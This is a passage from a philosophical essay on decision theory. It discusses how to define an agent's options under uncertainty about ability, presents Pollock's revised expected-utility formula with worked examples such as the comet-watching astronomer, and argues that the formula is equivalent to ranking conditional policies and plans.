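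The permissive sense of trying also has a drawback for decision theory. It makes attempts more widely available, but knowing that you will make an attempt gives you less information about its value. If trying to climb Everest can mean anything from buying a ticket to reaching the final ridge, then even when you are certain that you can try, most of the important possibilities still have to be distinguished among the consequences of trying.

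### The duplicate who is about to die

Koon raises a problem that affects decisions, attempts and movements alike. Two of Hedden's requirements were that agents be able to carry out their options, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. Koon relaxes the second, so that it applies only to agents who are alike in their *whole* internal state of mind, and argues that the two requirements still cannot both be true:

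1. For any agent at any time, there could be a duplicate in exactly the same state of mind who ceases to exist immediately afterwards.
2. A duplicate who ceases to exist immediately afterwards cannot carry out any of the options she seems to have.
3. If agents must be able to carry out their options, a duplicate who cannot carry out any of them has no options.
4. So any agent could have a duplicate with no options.
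5. If options depend only on the agent's state of mind, an agent who could have a duplicate with no options has no options either.
6. So no agent ever has any options.

The first premise requires only that something like a bus, a lightning bolt or a mountain lion is possible. The second relies on every action taking time, even making a decision. Koon exempts time travellers and godlike beings, who might decide instantly. According to Koon, Hedden accepted in a 2015 book that ideally rational agents would need no time to meet the demands of rationality, and that the rest of us fall short of the ideal through no fault of our own. Koon replies that this misses the point, because being imperfectly rational is different from going through life without a single option.

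The conclusion is absurd, so we must reject either the third premise or the fifth. Rejecting the third would remove the link between options and abilities. Decision theory could then recommend impossible actions, such as curing cancer last Tuesday, and people who died unexpectedly could deserve blame for not carrying out their best option after death. Koon therefore rejects the fifth premise and concludes that people's options depend partly on the world outside their minds.

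Weakening "able" to mean having only a general ability, in order to save both requirements, would count too many actions as options. Mullen distinguishes a general ability, which is a competence, from a specific ability, which also requires the right circumstances. The doomed duplicate has a general ability to make decisions until she dies, so if a general ability were enough, she would have as many options as anyone. But Andy Murray keeps his general ability to serve when he is nowhere near a tennis court, and serving is not one of his options there. I can't see a way to count the duplicate as able without also counting Murray as able to serve.

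Koon sees little reason to limit options to decisions if options must depend on the outside world anyway, and proposes to include bodily movements again. On this view, an option fully specifies what each muscle and mental faculty under the agent's conscious control will do over the next short interval. Koon argues that people often know which simple movements they can make at least as well as they know which decisions they can make.

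This may be a good account of what options are, but it does not make the expected-value formula safe to use on them. An agent may be able to make a movement and still doubt that she can, and the formula leaves out that doubt, as it did with the paralysed finger. Koon acknowledges this difficulty with the example of someone who can walk a tightrope across a canyon and believes that she can, but isn't certain. It seems reasonable for her to stay off the rope. Koon reports that Hedden has since abandoned the requirement that agents believe they can carry out their options, because he found no way to avoid this kind of objection.

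### Angels and imps

Hedden had considered a similar threat, which comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A demon is watching your brain and will strike you down if you are about to make a particular decision. You cannot make that decision, although nothing in your own mind rules it out. Hedden replies that if there is such a demon, you have lost the capacity to exercise your reason, and the demands of rationality no longer apply to you. If the blocked decision looks best, you cannot be required to make it, and you shouldn't make a worse one, so there is nothing you ought to *do*.

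Koon answers with an example involving a guardian angel. You have some savings and seem to have three choices: invest the money wisely, buy a dozen lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. The angel, who cares about your health but not your finances, will interfere with your brain only if you are about to choose the woodchipper. You have no wish to do that, but you have a gambling problem, so you buy the tickets. If being watched were enough to excuse you, nobody could criticise you for wasting your savings, but clearly they could.

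According to Koon, Hedden later narrowed the excuse to cases in which the demon blocks the decision that looks *best* to the agent. Koon therefore replaces the angel with an imp, who doesn't want you hurt but enjoys frustrating your attempts at self-improvement. The imp will stop you from investing but leaves you free to buy the tickets or to jump. Jumping would still be grossly irrational, so some rational demands apply to you even when the option that looks best to you is unavailable.

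The imp case is also awkward for Koon. Suppose you never think of investing the money, though you believe you could, and you buy the tickets of your own free will. If investing was not an option, buying the tickets was your best option, and you can't be criticized for what looks like a foolish choice. Koon accepts this as an unhappy consequence, but argues that Hedden's position is worse because it would excuse you for jumping too.

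The most telling case on the question of certainty is Mullen's example of Harry, who can make any decision he likes but suspects that a demon may be waiting to strike him down if he is about to make a particular one. Harry may know his own beliefs and desires perfectly and still not be certain which decisions he can make. Hedden's reply does not help, because it sets aside only agents whom a demon actually obstructs, and no demon is obstructing Harry.

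### Doing as much as one can

Mullen proposes that an agent's options are all and only the actions she is certain she can do, whether or not she is right. Her actual abilities matter only at the next step. According to decision theory, she then ought to do *as much as she can* of her best option, meaning every part of it that she can do. For this purpose, Mullen treats deciding as a part of trying, and trying as a part of doing.

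His example is Barry, who is certain that he can pull any one of three levers. Lever *a* pays the most, but if Barry tries to pull it, a demon will strike him down just before he succeeds. Pulling *a* is still his best option, but he cannot do it, so he ought to do as much of it as he can, which is to try. If the demon would strike before Barry could even decide, there is nothing he ought to do. The theory doesn't require the impossible in either case, so "ought" still implies "can", even though an option may be something the agent cannot do.

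Mullen uses another set of levers to reject the seemingly simpler view that an option must be something the agent both can do and is certain she can do. You can pull *a* and *b* but not *c*, though you are certain that you can pull *b* and *c* but not *a*. Pulling *a* or *c* would be great, and pulling *b* would be terrible. On this view, *b* is your only option, so you must pull it, even though you believe you could pull *c* and could in fact pull *a*.

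Mullen's rule also gives a partly attractive verdict on the imp. You are certain that you can decide to invest, and that is your best option, but you cannot do any part of it. As on Hedden's view, there is then nothing you ought to do. But Mullen adds, provisionally, that an agent ought *not* to take any option that is worth less than another. This forbids both the woodchipper and the lottery tickets, and so recovers the criticism that Koon had to give up. If those are the only choices the imp leaves you, you will do something forbidden whichever you take. Mullen accepts this because he thinks a duty not to do something may apply to people who cannot avoid doing it. But the rule does not reflect that buying the tickets is by far the smaller mistake.

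The rule covers people who are wrongly certain of their abilities. It does not by itself cover Harry, who is uncertain of his. Mullen handles agents like him by changing what counts as an option.

### Whether near-certainty is enough

Pollock concludes that there appear to be no infallibly performable actions, and that a theory restricted to them is therefore vacuous. He notes that some theorists are already committed to this conclusion, such as Brian Skyrms, who accepts strict coherence, the principle that only necessary truths have probability 1. It is never a necessary truth that you will be able to try something, since you might die first.

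The conclusion is hard to resist if taken literally. Koon's duplicates show that your state of mind never guarantees that you will live long enough to act, and it would be strange for your evidence to rule out every fatal accident, such as being hit by a bus or struck by lightning. But the restricted theory may not require literal certainty. Mullen suggests that an agent need only be certain that she can take each option, *setting aside* anything that would rule out every option, such as a heart attack.

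The suggestion works for the same reason as the diner's shortcut with the pizza and the pasta. A danger that is equally likely and equally bad whichever option you choose shrinks the difference between the options' values but cannot change their order. A 10% chance of a heart attack would not affect which of two levers ranks higher, while a 1% chance that only one of them would jam was enough to make the comparison unreliable. So the restriction is not vacuous if the agent's only doubts are about dangers shared equally by all the options.

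Few doubts are shared perfectly, though. A cramp may affect one arm and not the other, and an addiction may block one decision and leave the alternatives alone. Suppose you have credence e that you will fail if you set out to do A. Let V be EV(A), let F be the value of failing, and let B be the value of a safe alternative. Setting out to do A is worth (1 − e) · V + e · F, so the formula overstates it by e · (V − F). If A looks better than the alternative, it really is better only when

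e < (V − B) / (V − F)

The right-hand side is the largest doubt that the comparison can tolerate. It varies enormously between cases that this inquiry has already met:

| Choice | V | B | F | Largest tolerable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or book | 10 | 7 | 2 | 37.5% |
| Ford the creek or take the detour | 10 | 6 | −40 | 8% |
| Lever *b* or lever *a* | 100 | 100 | 0 | none |
| Drug A or no treatment | 1 | 0 | −100,000 | about 0.001% |

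The last row uses invented values for Jill, the doctor whose patient has a minor rash. Schwarz supposes that, given her evidence, there is a 0.01% chance that someone has swapped drug A with the lethal drug C. She is therefore 99.99% sure that opening the packet marked A would amount to giving drug A. On these values, even that much confidence, which most people would call certainty, is far too little to justify opening the packet, so she should leave the rash alone.

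Near-certainty is therefore good enough for many everyday choices, where failure does little harm and the options are not too close in value. This fits how people ordinarily think about ability. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (Storrs-Fox 2023) describes recent work by Alfred Mele, Romy Jaster and Chandra Sripada, according to which abilities are more or less fallible and often not sure-fire. But no fixed level of confidence, whether 99% or 99.99%, will work as a general requirement for counting an action as an option, because the tolerable doubt depends on how bad failure would be and how good the alternatives are. To check that her doubt is small enough, an agent needs at least a rough idea of (1 − e) · V + e · F, and with that she can compare the ordinary actions directly.

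## Pollock's revised measure of an action's worth

An agent that checks whether its doubts are small enough to ignore already has to consider how bad failure would be. Pollock proposes to include this consideration in the measure of an action's worth. He keeps ordinary actions, such as going to a film, and looks for a number that falls as they become harder to perform. He starts with the simplest correction to expected value, finds a case that it gets wrong, and corrects it again.

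### The cost of a failed attempt

The simplest correction is to multiply an action's expected value by the chance of succeeding at it:

EV(A) · P(A given try-A)

Pollock rejects this because an action's value comes from several sources. The agent usually has to succeed to achieve its goals, but trying may use up resources and have side effects whether or not it succeeds. Someone who tries and fails to move a boulder with a pry bar has still used energy and may have pulled a back muscle.

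Suppose that moving the boulder is worth 10, the effort costs 4, and an attempt has a 30% chance of success. Given that the person moves the boulder, they are 6 better off, so the corrected value is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 and the job looks worth doing. But they pay the 4 every time and get the 10 only three times in ten:

EV(try to move it) = 10 × 0.3 − 4 = −1

They should leave the boulder where it is. Multiplying by the probability of success was a mistake because it reduced the cost, from 4 to 1.2, as well as the prize. Pollock therefore uses EV(try-A), which averages over successful and failed attempts, weighted by their probabilities, and so needs no separate factor for success.

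### The chance of being unable to try

EV(try-A) is what a working decision analyst would calculate, but it is misleading when the agent may never get to make the attempt. In Pollock's example, you are playing a war game and thinking of attacking your opponent with an airplane, which the opponent may destroy before you can use it. EV(try to attack) covers only the possibilities in which you try, and you can try only if the airplane survives. It may therefore be just as high when the airplane has a 99% chance of being destroyed as when it has a 1% chance. The expected value of going to the film had the same fault in the bus strike example.

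If the airplane were certain to be destroyed, you could simply remove the attack from your list of alternatives. A mere doubt should instead count against the attack in proportion to its size, so the obvious remedy is to multiply by the chance of being able to try:

EV(try-A) · P(can-try-A)

Pollock uses small sums of money to show why this fails too. You will get $10 whatever you do. If you do A you will get another $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try A, though you are sure to succeed if you try. If you do B you will get another $1, and you are sure that you can try B and that you would succeed. A is clearly the better choice, since an even chance of an extra $10 beats an extra $1 for certain. But the formula gives

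A: $20 × 0.5 = $10

B: $11 × 1 = $11

Multiplying the whole $20 by 0.5 treats you as leaving with nothing if you cannot try A, when in fact you would leave with $10. Your choice affects only the extra amounts, so the discount should apply only to them:

A: $10 × 0.5 = $5

B: $1 × 1 = $1

### Doing nothing as the baseline

To work out how much an action adds, Pollock compares it with the null action, nil, which is performing none of the alternatives under consideration. Nil need not be one of the agent's options, because it only helps with the calculation. The natural measure of what trying A adds is then EV(try-A) − EV(nil), which is $10 for A and $1 for B.

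This measure needs one more correction. Suppose you have no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery whose prize is a $20 bill. Rotating a $20 bill through 360 degrees in your hand would neither gain nor lose you anything. But you can't try it without a bill, which you have only if you win, so EV(try to rotate the bill) is $20, while EV(nil) is a tiny fraction of a cent. The difference is almost $20, and all of it comes from winning the lottery.

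The discount for being unable to try makes this mistake smaller but doesn't remove it. With an even chance of winning, EV(nil) would be $10, and rotating the bill would score 0.5 × ($20 − $10) = $5. It would then rank above an action certain to earn you $4. Rotating the bill looks good because an agent that rotates it must have won the lottery, much as raising one's arms looked good in Schwarz's example because an agent that raises its arms cannot be a brain in a vat.

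Pollock solves this by comparing trying with doing nothing only in circumstances where the agent can try. A lottery winner has $20 whether or not they rotate the bill, so rotating it adds nothing.

### The formula

These corrections give the following definition:

Pollock's expected utility of A = P(can-try-A) · [EV(try-A) − EV(nil given can-try-A)]

where

EV(nil given can-try-A) = Σ U(O) · P(O given nil and can-try-A)

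Decision theorists generally use "expected utility" and "expected value" interchangeably, but Pollock gives them different meanings. His rule is to choose an action whose expected utility, in his sense, is at least as high as every alternative's. If the agent is certain that it cannot try A, the expression in brackets is undefined, so he stipulates that A's expected utility is 0.

The first factor, P(can-try-A), is the probability that the agent can attempt A. When an action has several steps, it may not be obvious which doubts lower this probability and which lower EV(try-A). Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, gives the example of making tea. You put the water on to boil, open the cupboard and find that you have run out of tea. You can't continue, but you did try to make tea. If you hadn't even been able to try to heat the water,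 you couldn't have tried to make tea. So doubt about whether you can try the first step lowers P(can-try-A), while doubt about whether you have tea lowers EV(try-A).

EV(try-A) is the average value of an attempt at A, taking into account its costs and the chance that it fails. Pollock adds in the 2003 paper that this should be the value of trying A *and none of the other alternatives*, because otherwise the value assigned to one action would reflect the chance of also performing another.

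The remaining term, EV(nil given can-try-A), is the agent's expected value if it can try A but does none of the alternatives. Subtracting it removes the value the agent would expect anyway, including the value of any good fortune that made the attempt possible.

When A is infallibly performable, the agent is certain that it can try A and certain to succeed, so the formula reduces to EV(A) − EV(nil). If all the alternatives are infallibly performable, the formula subtracts EV(nil) from each and ranks them as ordinary expected value does. The usual theory is therefore a special case of Pollock's.

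### A change for causal decision theory

The 2003 paper adopts causal decision theory but replaces the term EV(try-A) in the formula with EV(try-A given can-try-A). This can make a difference on the causal reading, because the agent keeps its present credences about everything its action cannot influence, and being able to try may be evidence about some of those things. It makes no difference on the evidential reading, since an agent that tries must have been able to try.

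Pollock returns to the airplane to show this. If it is still there when you need it, that may be partly because earlier attacks crippled the enemy's air force, in which case your own attack is more likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the enemy is already crippled. The airplane is certain to survive if so, and has a 20% chance otherwise. An attack has a 90% chance of success against a crippled enemy and a 30% chance against an intact one. Then

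P(airplane survives) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

P(crippled given airplane survives) = 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83

If you ignore the evidence from the airplane's survival, the attack has a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% chance of success. If you take it into account, the chance is about 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.3 = 80%. These figures are invented for illustration. The higher one is the correct one to use because you will attack only if the airplane has survived, and an enemy that has left it alone is probably in poor shape.

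### Moving the zero point

Since the zero point of a utility scale is a convention, adding the same number to every utility should not affect which action is best. It never does under the ordinary expected-value formula, because every action's expected value rises by that number. But if one adds a constant c to every utility, then

EV(try-A) · P(can-try-A)

rises by c · P(can-try-A), which is a larger increase for actions that the agent is more confident of being able to try. A large enough constant can therefore reverse the ranking.

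In the case of the guaranteed $10, the constant is the guaranteed sum, g. Discounting the totals gives 0.5 × (10 + g) for A and 1 + g for B, so A scores higher if g is less than $8, B scores higher if g is more than $8, and they tie at $8. But nothing you do affects g, so it should not matter to your choice.

In Pollock's formula the constant appears twice inside the brackets and cancels:

P(can-try-A) · [(EV(try-A) + c) − (EV(nil given can-try-A) + c)]

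Changing the unit of utility also leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, since multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies every action's score by the same number. Pollock notes that people applying the classical theory often calculate with gains over doing nothing instead of total values, because both give the same ranking. They have to use the gains once the formula discounts an action for the chance that the agent will be unable to try it.

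### A night with a comet

An amateur astronomer is deciding how to spend Saturday night. A comet will be visible only that night, and it is too faint to photograph without a telescope. She has asked to borrow one from a library and thinks there is an 80% chance that it will arrive in time. If it does, she can keep it for a month, which is worth 10 to her whatever she does on Saturday. Staying up in the cold would be worth -5, there is a 60% chance that the sky will be clear enough, and a photograph would be worth 30. Instead of waiting for the telescope, she could visit her sister, which would be worth 11. But she has to buy the train ticket today, and if she goes, she will miss the comet. Everything else she cares about is worth a total of 100 whichever she chooses.

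For the comet,

P(can-try) = 0.8

EV(try) = 100 + 10 − 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 123

EV(nil given can-try) = 100 + 10 = 110

so its expected utility in Pollock's sense is 0.8 × (123 − 110) = 10.4.

She is certain that she can visit her sister, and the telescope may still arrive while she is away, so

EV(try) = 100 + 0.8 × 10 + 11 = 119

EV(nil) = 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 108

and the visit's expected utility is 119 − 108 = 11. She should therefore buy the train ticket, though it is close. Each correction along the way to Pollock's formula would have changed the verdict:

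| Measure | Comet | Sister | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV(A) | 135 | 119 | comet |
| EV(A) · P(A given try-A) | 81 | 119 | sister |
| EV(try-A) | 123 | 119 | comet |
| EV(try-A) · P(can-try-A) | 98.4 | 119 | sister |
| P(can-try-A) · [EV(try-A) − EV(nil)] | 12 | 11 | comet |
| Pollock's expected utility | 10.4 | 11 | sister |

The two measures that discount total values also rank the sister higher, but only because of where the zero point happens to be. If the astronomer moved it so that everything else was worth −10 instead of 100, EV(A) · P(A given try-A) would be 15 for the comet and 9 for the sister, and EV(try-A) · P(can-try-A) would be 10.4 for the comet and 9 for the sister. The rankings in the other rows would not change.

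One can check the final answer without the formula. If she commits her evening to the comet, she has an 80% chance of an attempt worth 123 and a 20% chance of an empty evening worth 100, which averages 118.4. That is 0.6 less than the 119 she can expect from visiting her sister, the same as the difference between 11 and 10.4.

### Advantages over restriction

Pollock's measure works even if no action is certain to be available and the agent's doubts are too large to ignore, because the formula includes those doubts. It also evaluates the actions people deliberate about, so Jane, the hiker at the creek, can compare fording it with looking for an easier crossing. She doesn't need a further theory to turn a verdict about her decisions into one about fording.

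The formula is also less sensitive than EV(try-A) to disputes about what counts as trying. On the causal reading, it adds up the difference trying would make in each possible situation in which the agent can try, weighted by that situation's probability. If trying would make no difference in a situation, that situation adds nothing to the sum, whether we say the agent tries and fails or can't try.

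The arm-raising example shows how this helps. On the earlier figures, there is a 0.1% chance that you are paralysed or a brain in a vat, which would be worth −1000, and trying to raise your arms takes effort worth −0.5. If paralysed people and brains in vats can try to raise their arms, then P(can-try) is 1 and the expected utility of raising them is −1.5 − (−1) = −0.5. If they cannot try, then P(can-try) is 0.999 and the expected utility is 0.999 × (−0.5 − 0), which is again about −0.5. Either way, raising your arms is a slight waste of effort. Someone who ranks attempts by EV(try-A) must first settle whether they can try, because if they cannot, trying again gets a higher value for ruling out that you are one of them.

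Adam Morton calls "try" a subtle and ambiguous word in his review of *Thinking about Acting*, the 2006 book in which Pollock developed the theory further. Morton reports Pollock's reply that at least some of the ambiguities do not affect the differences in value between actions. The arms example supports that reply. But the ambiguity matters when a hopeless attempt is expensive, because counting it as an attempt adds its cost to the calculation.

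Pollock's measure also has an advantage in evaluating plans with several steps. The total expected values of the steps cannot simply be added up, since each includes everything the agent would have had anyway. Pollock's scores measure gains, and Pollock proves that, for the simplest plans, whose steps are in a fixed order and impose no conditions on one another, the expected utility of the whole is the sum of what each step adds once the agent has tried the earlier ones. The proof assumes that the agent's actions are not evidence about the background facts that affect their outcomes.

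### What the agent has to know

The measure requires more information than ordinary expected value does. For each action, the agent needs the probability that it will be able to try the action when the time comes, which depends partly on what it will then know and believe.

Pollock allows the probability here to be the agent's credence, but prefers a mixed kind, roughly the objective probability given everything the agent justifiably believes. On that view, a hiker cannot raise the expected utility of fording a creek by being sure she will make it if her confidence in her strength is unjustified. In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock goes further and argues that subjective probability makes no sense for realistic agents.

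The baseline is the most troublesome of the new inputs, because the null action depends on which alternatives are on the list. Suppose that A is worth 20 and you have a 50% chance of being able to try it, that B is worth 11 and certain to be available, and that if you do neither you will read a book, which is worth 10. With only A and B on the list, reading the book is what you would do under nil, and the scores are

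A: 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5

B: 11 − 10 = 1

Now add reading the book to the list. Nil becomes doing none of the three, which might mean staring at the wall. If that is worth 0, then

A: 0.5 × (20 − 0) = 10

B: 11 − 0 = 11

Book: 10 − 0 = 10

and B is now the best choice. But reading the book was always possible and is worse than B, so it is odd that listing it should make B better than A. If you would read the book on finding that you couldn't try A, then the first pair of scores is the right one. The formula therefore needs a realistic account of what the agent would do if it did none of the things it is considering, and Pollock's definition of nil does not guarantee one. Mullen adds that "doing nothing" can include being struck down just before making a decision, which is hardly a neutral baseline.

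Morton objects that these requirements fit awkwardly with the book's aim of describing how agents with limited memory and computing power should decide. An agent that doesn't know which acts it can perform has to do more complicated reasoning than an idealised agent, and trying to allow for its limited capacities may overwhelm them. People also make slips, so a procedure that takes little computation when followed correctly may still be a bad one to try to follow. Morton acknowledges Pollock's arguments at each stage that the computation is manageable. But the comet example gives the objection some support, because the astronomer had to get several estimates right to settle a choice by a margin of 0.6.

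The formula also ignores the chance that an agent will fail to try something they can try. In the grocery store case, you *can* try to go, so P(can-try) is 1, and EV(try) covers only the possibilities in which you do try. The trip therefore scores 10 and gardening 6, although deciding to go was worth only 5 because you might get distracted. Pollock wants this result, but the same reasoning favours Professor Procrastinate's accepting the invitation and writing the article, even though he is sure to put off the writing forever. Anyone who agrees with Hedden that he should decline will consider that a defect.

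Pollock concedes that the definition looks rather ad hoc, since he adjusted a formula until it gave the right answers. He defends it by arguing that it ranks actions in the same order as ordinary expected value ranks conditional plans to attempt those actions if an attempt turns out to be possible.

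## Why the revised measure amounts to ranking conditional policies

People often decide in advance what to do if something turns out to be true. A driver may decide before leaving home which route to take if there is construction on the usual one. Pollock calls such a plan a conditional policy. To justify his formula, he needs a simple form of this policy, which is to do A if a condition C holds and to perform the null action, nil, if it doesn't. Whether C holds must be settled before the time comes to do A.

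An agent adopting the policy doesn't yet know which case it will be in, so the policy's expected value averages over both:

EV(A if C) = P(C) · EV(A given C) + P(not-C) · EV(nil given not-C)

EV(A given C) is the expected value of A assuming that C holds, while EV(A if C) is the expected value of the policy of doing A if C holds, taking into account that C may not hold. Opening an umbrella may be well worth doing given that it rains, but in a desert, where rain is unlikely, a policy of opening one if it rains adds almost nothing to the expected value of a walk.

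### From policies to the formula

Doing nothing has an expected value that we can split into the same two cases:

EV(nil) = P(C) · EV(nil given C) + P(not-C) · EV(nil given not-C)

When C fails, an agent following the policy does nothing anyway. The last term is therefore the same in both equations, and it disappears when we subtract the value of doing nothing from the value of the policy:

EV(A if C) − EV(nil) = P(C) · [EV(A given C) − EV(nil given C)]

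In words, the policy gains whatever A gains when C holds, multiplied by the probability that C holds. Now let the action be trying to do A, and let the condition be that the agent can try:

EV(try-A if can-try-A) − EV(nil) = P(can-try-A) · [EV(try-A given can-try-A) − EV(nil given can-try-A)]

The right-hand side is Pollock's expected utility of A, in the version that suits both readings of "given". Subtracting the constant EV(nil) from the value of every policy does not change how the policies rank. So one action has a higher expected utility than another exactly when the policy of trying it if possible has the higher expected value.

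In the ten-dollar case, the policies are worth

EV(try A if you can) = 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $10 = $15

EV(try B if you can) = 1 × $11 = $11

Doing nothing is worth $10, so the gains are $5 and $1, as before.

Pollock thinks this explains why his formula works. Agents cannot be sure that they will perform an action, or even try to, so in his view choosing an action amounts to deciding to try it if one can. This seems right about many choices. For example, a commander who chooses to attack with a certain airplane is deciding to use it if the enemy has not already destroyed it. Outside events also cannot make an agent break such a policy, because an agent that cannot try the action complies by doing nothing.

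The agent can still break a conditional policy by not trying when it could, as in the grocery store case. Mullen's criticism of these policies concerns a further doubt about whether the agent can even decide.

### Revision or restriction

The theorem makes it harder to say which of the two responses Pollock has given. He presents his proposal as a revision, which keeps ordinary actions and changes the measure. But keeping the ordinary measure and applying it only to policies of the form "try A if you can" gives the same ranking. That is a restriction, like the proposal to evaluate only decisions, except that a policy is not an action. Pollock accepts this description too, saying that anyone who regards decision theory as abstract mathematics can take him to be proposing that it rank conditional policies.

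The contrast between the two responses therefore depends partly on what counts as an action, though the advice is the same either way. If actions are things like going to a film, Pollock has changed how to measure them, but if an action is whatever the expected-value formula ranks, he has kept the measure and changed what it applies to.

The advice depends on which restriction one adopts. In the grocery store case, ranking decisions favours gardening, while ranking policies favours the store. Describing both theories as restrictions doesn't settle which is right.

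### What the equivalence takes for granted

To apply the ordinary formula to a policy, one needs the probability of each outcome given that policy. Pollock has to define this, and describes the result as an extension of classical decision theory:

P(O given the policy) = P(C) · P(O given A and C) + P(not-C) · P(O given nil and not-C)

The definition keeps the probability of C at the agent's present credence. An evidential theorist who used the ratio formula directly might get a different answer. Suppose we treat the policy in the ten-dollar case as the proposition that you carry it out, so that either you can try A and you do, or you can't and you do nothing. Suppose also that you hardly ever take such chances. Your credence is 0.01 that you will be able to try A and will try it, and 0.49 that you will be unable to try it and will do nothing. Given that one of these happens, the probability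 that you could try A is 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.02, and the policy is worth

$20 × 0.02 + $10 × 0.98 = $10.20

which is less than the $11 for B. The value is so low because learning that you had carried out the policy would mostly tell you that the chance never came. Pollock's definition avoids this, as it should, since adopting a policy doesn't make its condition less likely to hold. But an evidential theorist who wants to rank policies in this way needs his definition as well as a new list of options.

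The proof also assumes that doing nothing is not evidence about C. We split EV(nil) into two cases and weighted them by P(C) and P(not-C), which is correct only under that assumption. This is not a problem on the causal reading, because the agent keeps its credences about everything it cannot influence, but on the evidential reading the assumption can fail.

The example of the astronomer who hopes to borrow a telescope shows how the two rankings can disagree. Suppose that visiting her sister is worth 10 instead of 11, so that the comet policy is worth 118.4 and the visit 118. Suppose too that she would probably not spend Saturday idle if the telescope had come. The chance that it came is then 50% given that she does nothing, but 80% both overall and given that she visits her sister. This lowers EV(nil) from 108 to 105 and raises the visit's score on Pollock's formula from 10 to 13, while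 the comet's score stays at 10.4. The visit now ranks first on the formula, although the comet policy is still worth more. The two rankings always agree under causal decision theory, which Pollock prefers, and the example gives anyone who likes his theorem a reason to share that preference.

Pollock also leaves open whether the axioms of classical decision theory remain reasonable when the things they rank are conditional policies. The classical theorists derived the rule that people should maximise expected value from axioms, but their axioms rank different things. Savage's govern rational choice between acts, and he defines an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state of the world. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's concern preferences between consequences, which include taking part in lotteries. Jeffrey's concern preferences between states of affairs, and he identifies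 actions with the states of affairs an agent can make true. Pollock says that answering the question would take a careful examination of these theories, which he doesn't attempt.

Conditional policies may fit some decision theories better than others. A policy fits Savage's definition of an act quite naturally, since it can assign one consequence to a state in which the agent is able to try and another to a state in which the agent isn't. The $10.20 calculation suggests that policies fit less easily into Jeffrey's theory.

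### A policy with a fallback

It would often be foolish to do nothing on finding that A is impossible. Consider an invented variation on the ten-dollar case. A adds $10 but has only a 5% chance of being available, and B adds $1 for certain. You can do only one of them, and you will learn whether A is available while there is still time to do B. Pollock's measure gives

A: 0.05 × $10 = $0.50

B: 1 × $1 = $1

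so B is the better choice. But you could also plan to do A if possible and B otherwise, which adds

0.05 × $10 + 0.95 × $1 = $1.45

This plan beats B whenever A is worth more than B and has any chance of being available, because waiting to find out is free. Even if waiting cost money, it would be worth paying up to 45 cents.

The example doesn't refute the theorem, since B is the better of the two simple policies. But the best plan was not on the list. Using Pollock's measure to shorten the list before combining actions into plans would also be a mistake, because A has the lower score and an agent that discarded it would lose its chance of the $10.

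Pollock mentions richer policies of the form "do A if C, and do B if not" in a footnote, but says that his argument needs only the simple form. He refers readers to his paper *Causal probability* for some of the others. That paper defines conditional probabilities that an agent can use to evaluate policies containing contingent plans.

Adding fallbacks also removes the earlier difficulty with the null action, in which listing a book as one of the alternatives made B overtake A. If each policy instead specifies what to do whether or not A is available, the values in that example are

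| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| A if possible, otherwise B | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 11 = 15.5 |
| A if possible, otherwise the book | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 |
| B | 11 |
| The book | 10 |

None of these figures depends on what the agent would do if it took none of the listed actions. The null action represented an unspecified fallback.

A fallback is useful only if the agent finds out in time that it needs one. The astronomer must buy her train ticket before she knows whether the telescope will come, so she cannot plan to visit her sister if it doesn't come. The simple comparison is therefore the right one for her. Pollock allows for this in his work on planning by making later steps depend on what the agent believes when it reaches them. A driver can plan to choose her route based on whether she believes a road is under construction, but she cannot plan to respond to roadworks she doesn't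 know about.

The number of policies also grows quickly. If each action may be unavailable, an agent can rank three actions in six orders and ten actions in more than three million.

### From actions to plans

Pollock came to believe that agents should choose plans rather than single actions, for reasons that have little to do with fallbacks. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, imagines an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. It could carry both at once, but might damage the springs. Some invented figures show the problem. Let each delivery be worth 10, let each trip cost 1, and let the risk to the springs cost 5. Then

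Carry the gold: 10 − 1 = 9

Carry the silver: 10 − 1 = 9

Carry both on one trip: 20 − 1 − 5 = 14

Carrying both is the best single action, so an agent that compared its actions one at a time would overload the truck. But if there is time for two trips, carrying the gold and then the silver is worth 18. Pollock concludes that carrying the gold alone is rational only because it belongs to a good plan. In *Are Plans Necessary?*, McDermott (2008) also considers the view that an agent's options are generally complex courses of action extending into the future, rather than actions it could perform now.

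The equivalence with policies also holds for plans. Suppose a plan's steps come in a fixed order and impose no conditions on one another. Pollock argues that adopting the plan means adopting a series of policies: try the first step if you can, then try the second if you can and have tried the first, and so on. The plan's expected utility is the amount this series gains over doing nothing.

Pollock denies that a rational agent adopts whichever plan has the highest expected utility, because he thinks there is usually no such plan. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Delivering it to the first office is better than delivering it to the second. But delivering it to the second office and then recharging the battery may be better still, and delivering it to the first office and then recharging is better than that. Since one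 can nearly always add a worthwhile errand to a plan, nearly every plan has a better competitor, and a rule that permits only the best plan would permit none.

One could stop the series by comparing only plans that cover an agent's whole life and every situation it might meet. But an agent that distinguished situations by just 300 yes-or-no features would have to plan for more situations than there are elementary particles in the universe.

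Pollock's alternative, "locally global planning", starts from the agent's *master plan*, which combines all the plans the agent has adopted and not yet carried out. The master plan specifies nothing for situations that none of those plans covers. An agent should change its master plan if and only if the change raises the master plan's expected value. A change may remove old plans as well as add new ones, so the agent with the truck can replace its single overloaded trip with two safe ones.

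The rule also applies when you already plan to do B. Deciding to do A if it turns out to be possible, with B as the fallback, raises the expected gain from $1 to $1.45, so you should make the change even if you haven't considered every other policy.

Pollock distinguishes this from satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's idea of accepting any plan whose value reaches a set threshold and remaining content with it. Pollock's agent may act on any plan that is better than doing nothing, but should replace it if the agent finds a better one before acting.

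### Whether a limited agent could follow this advice

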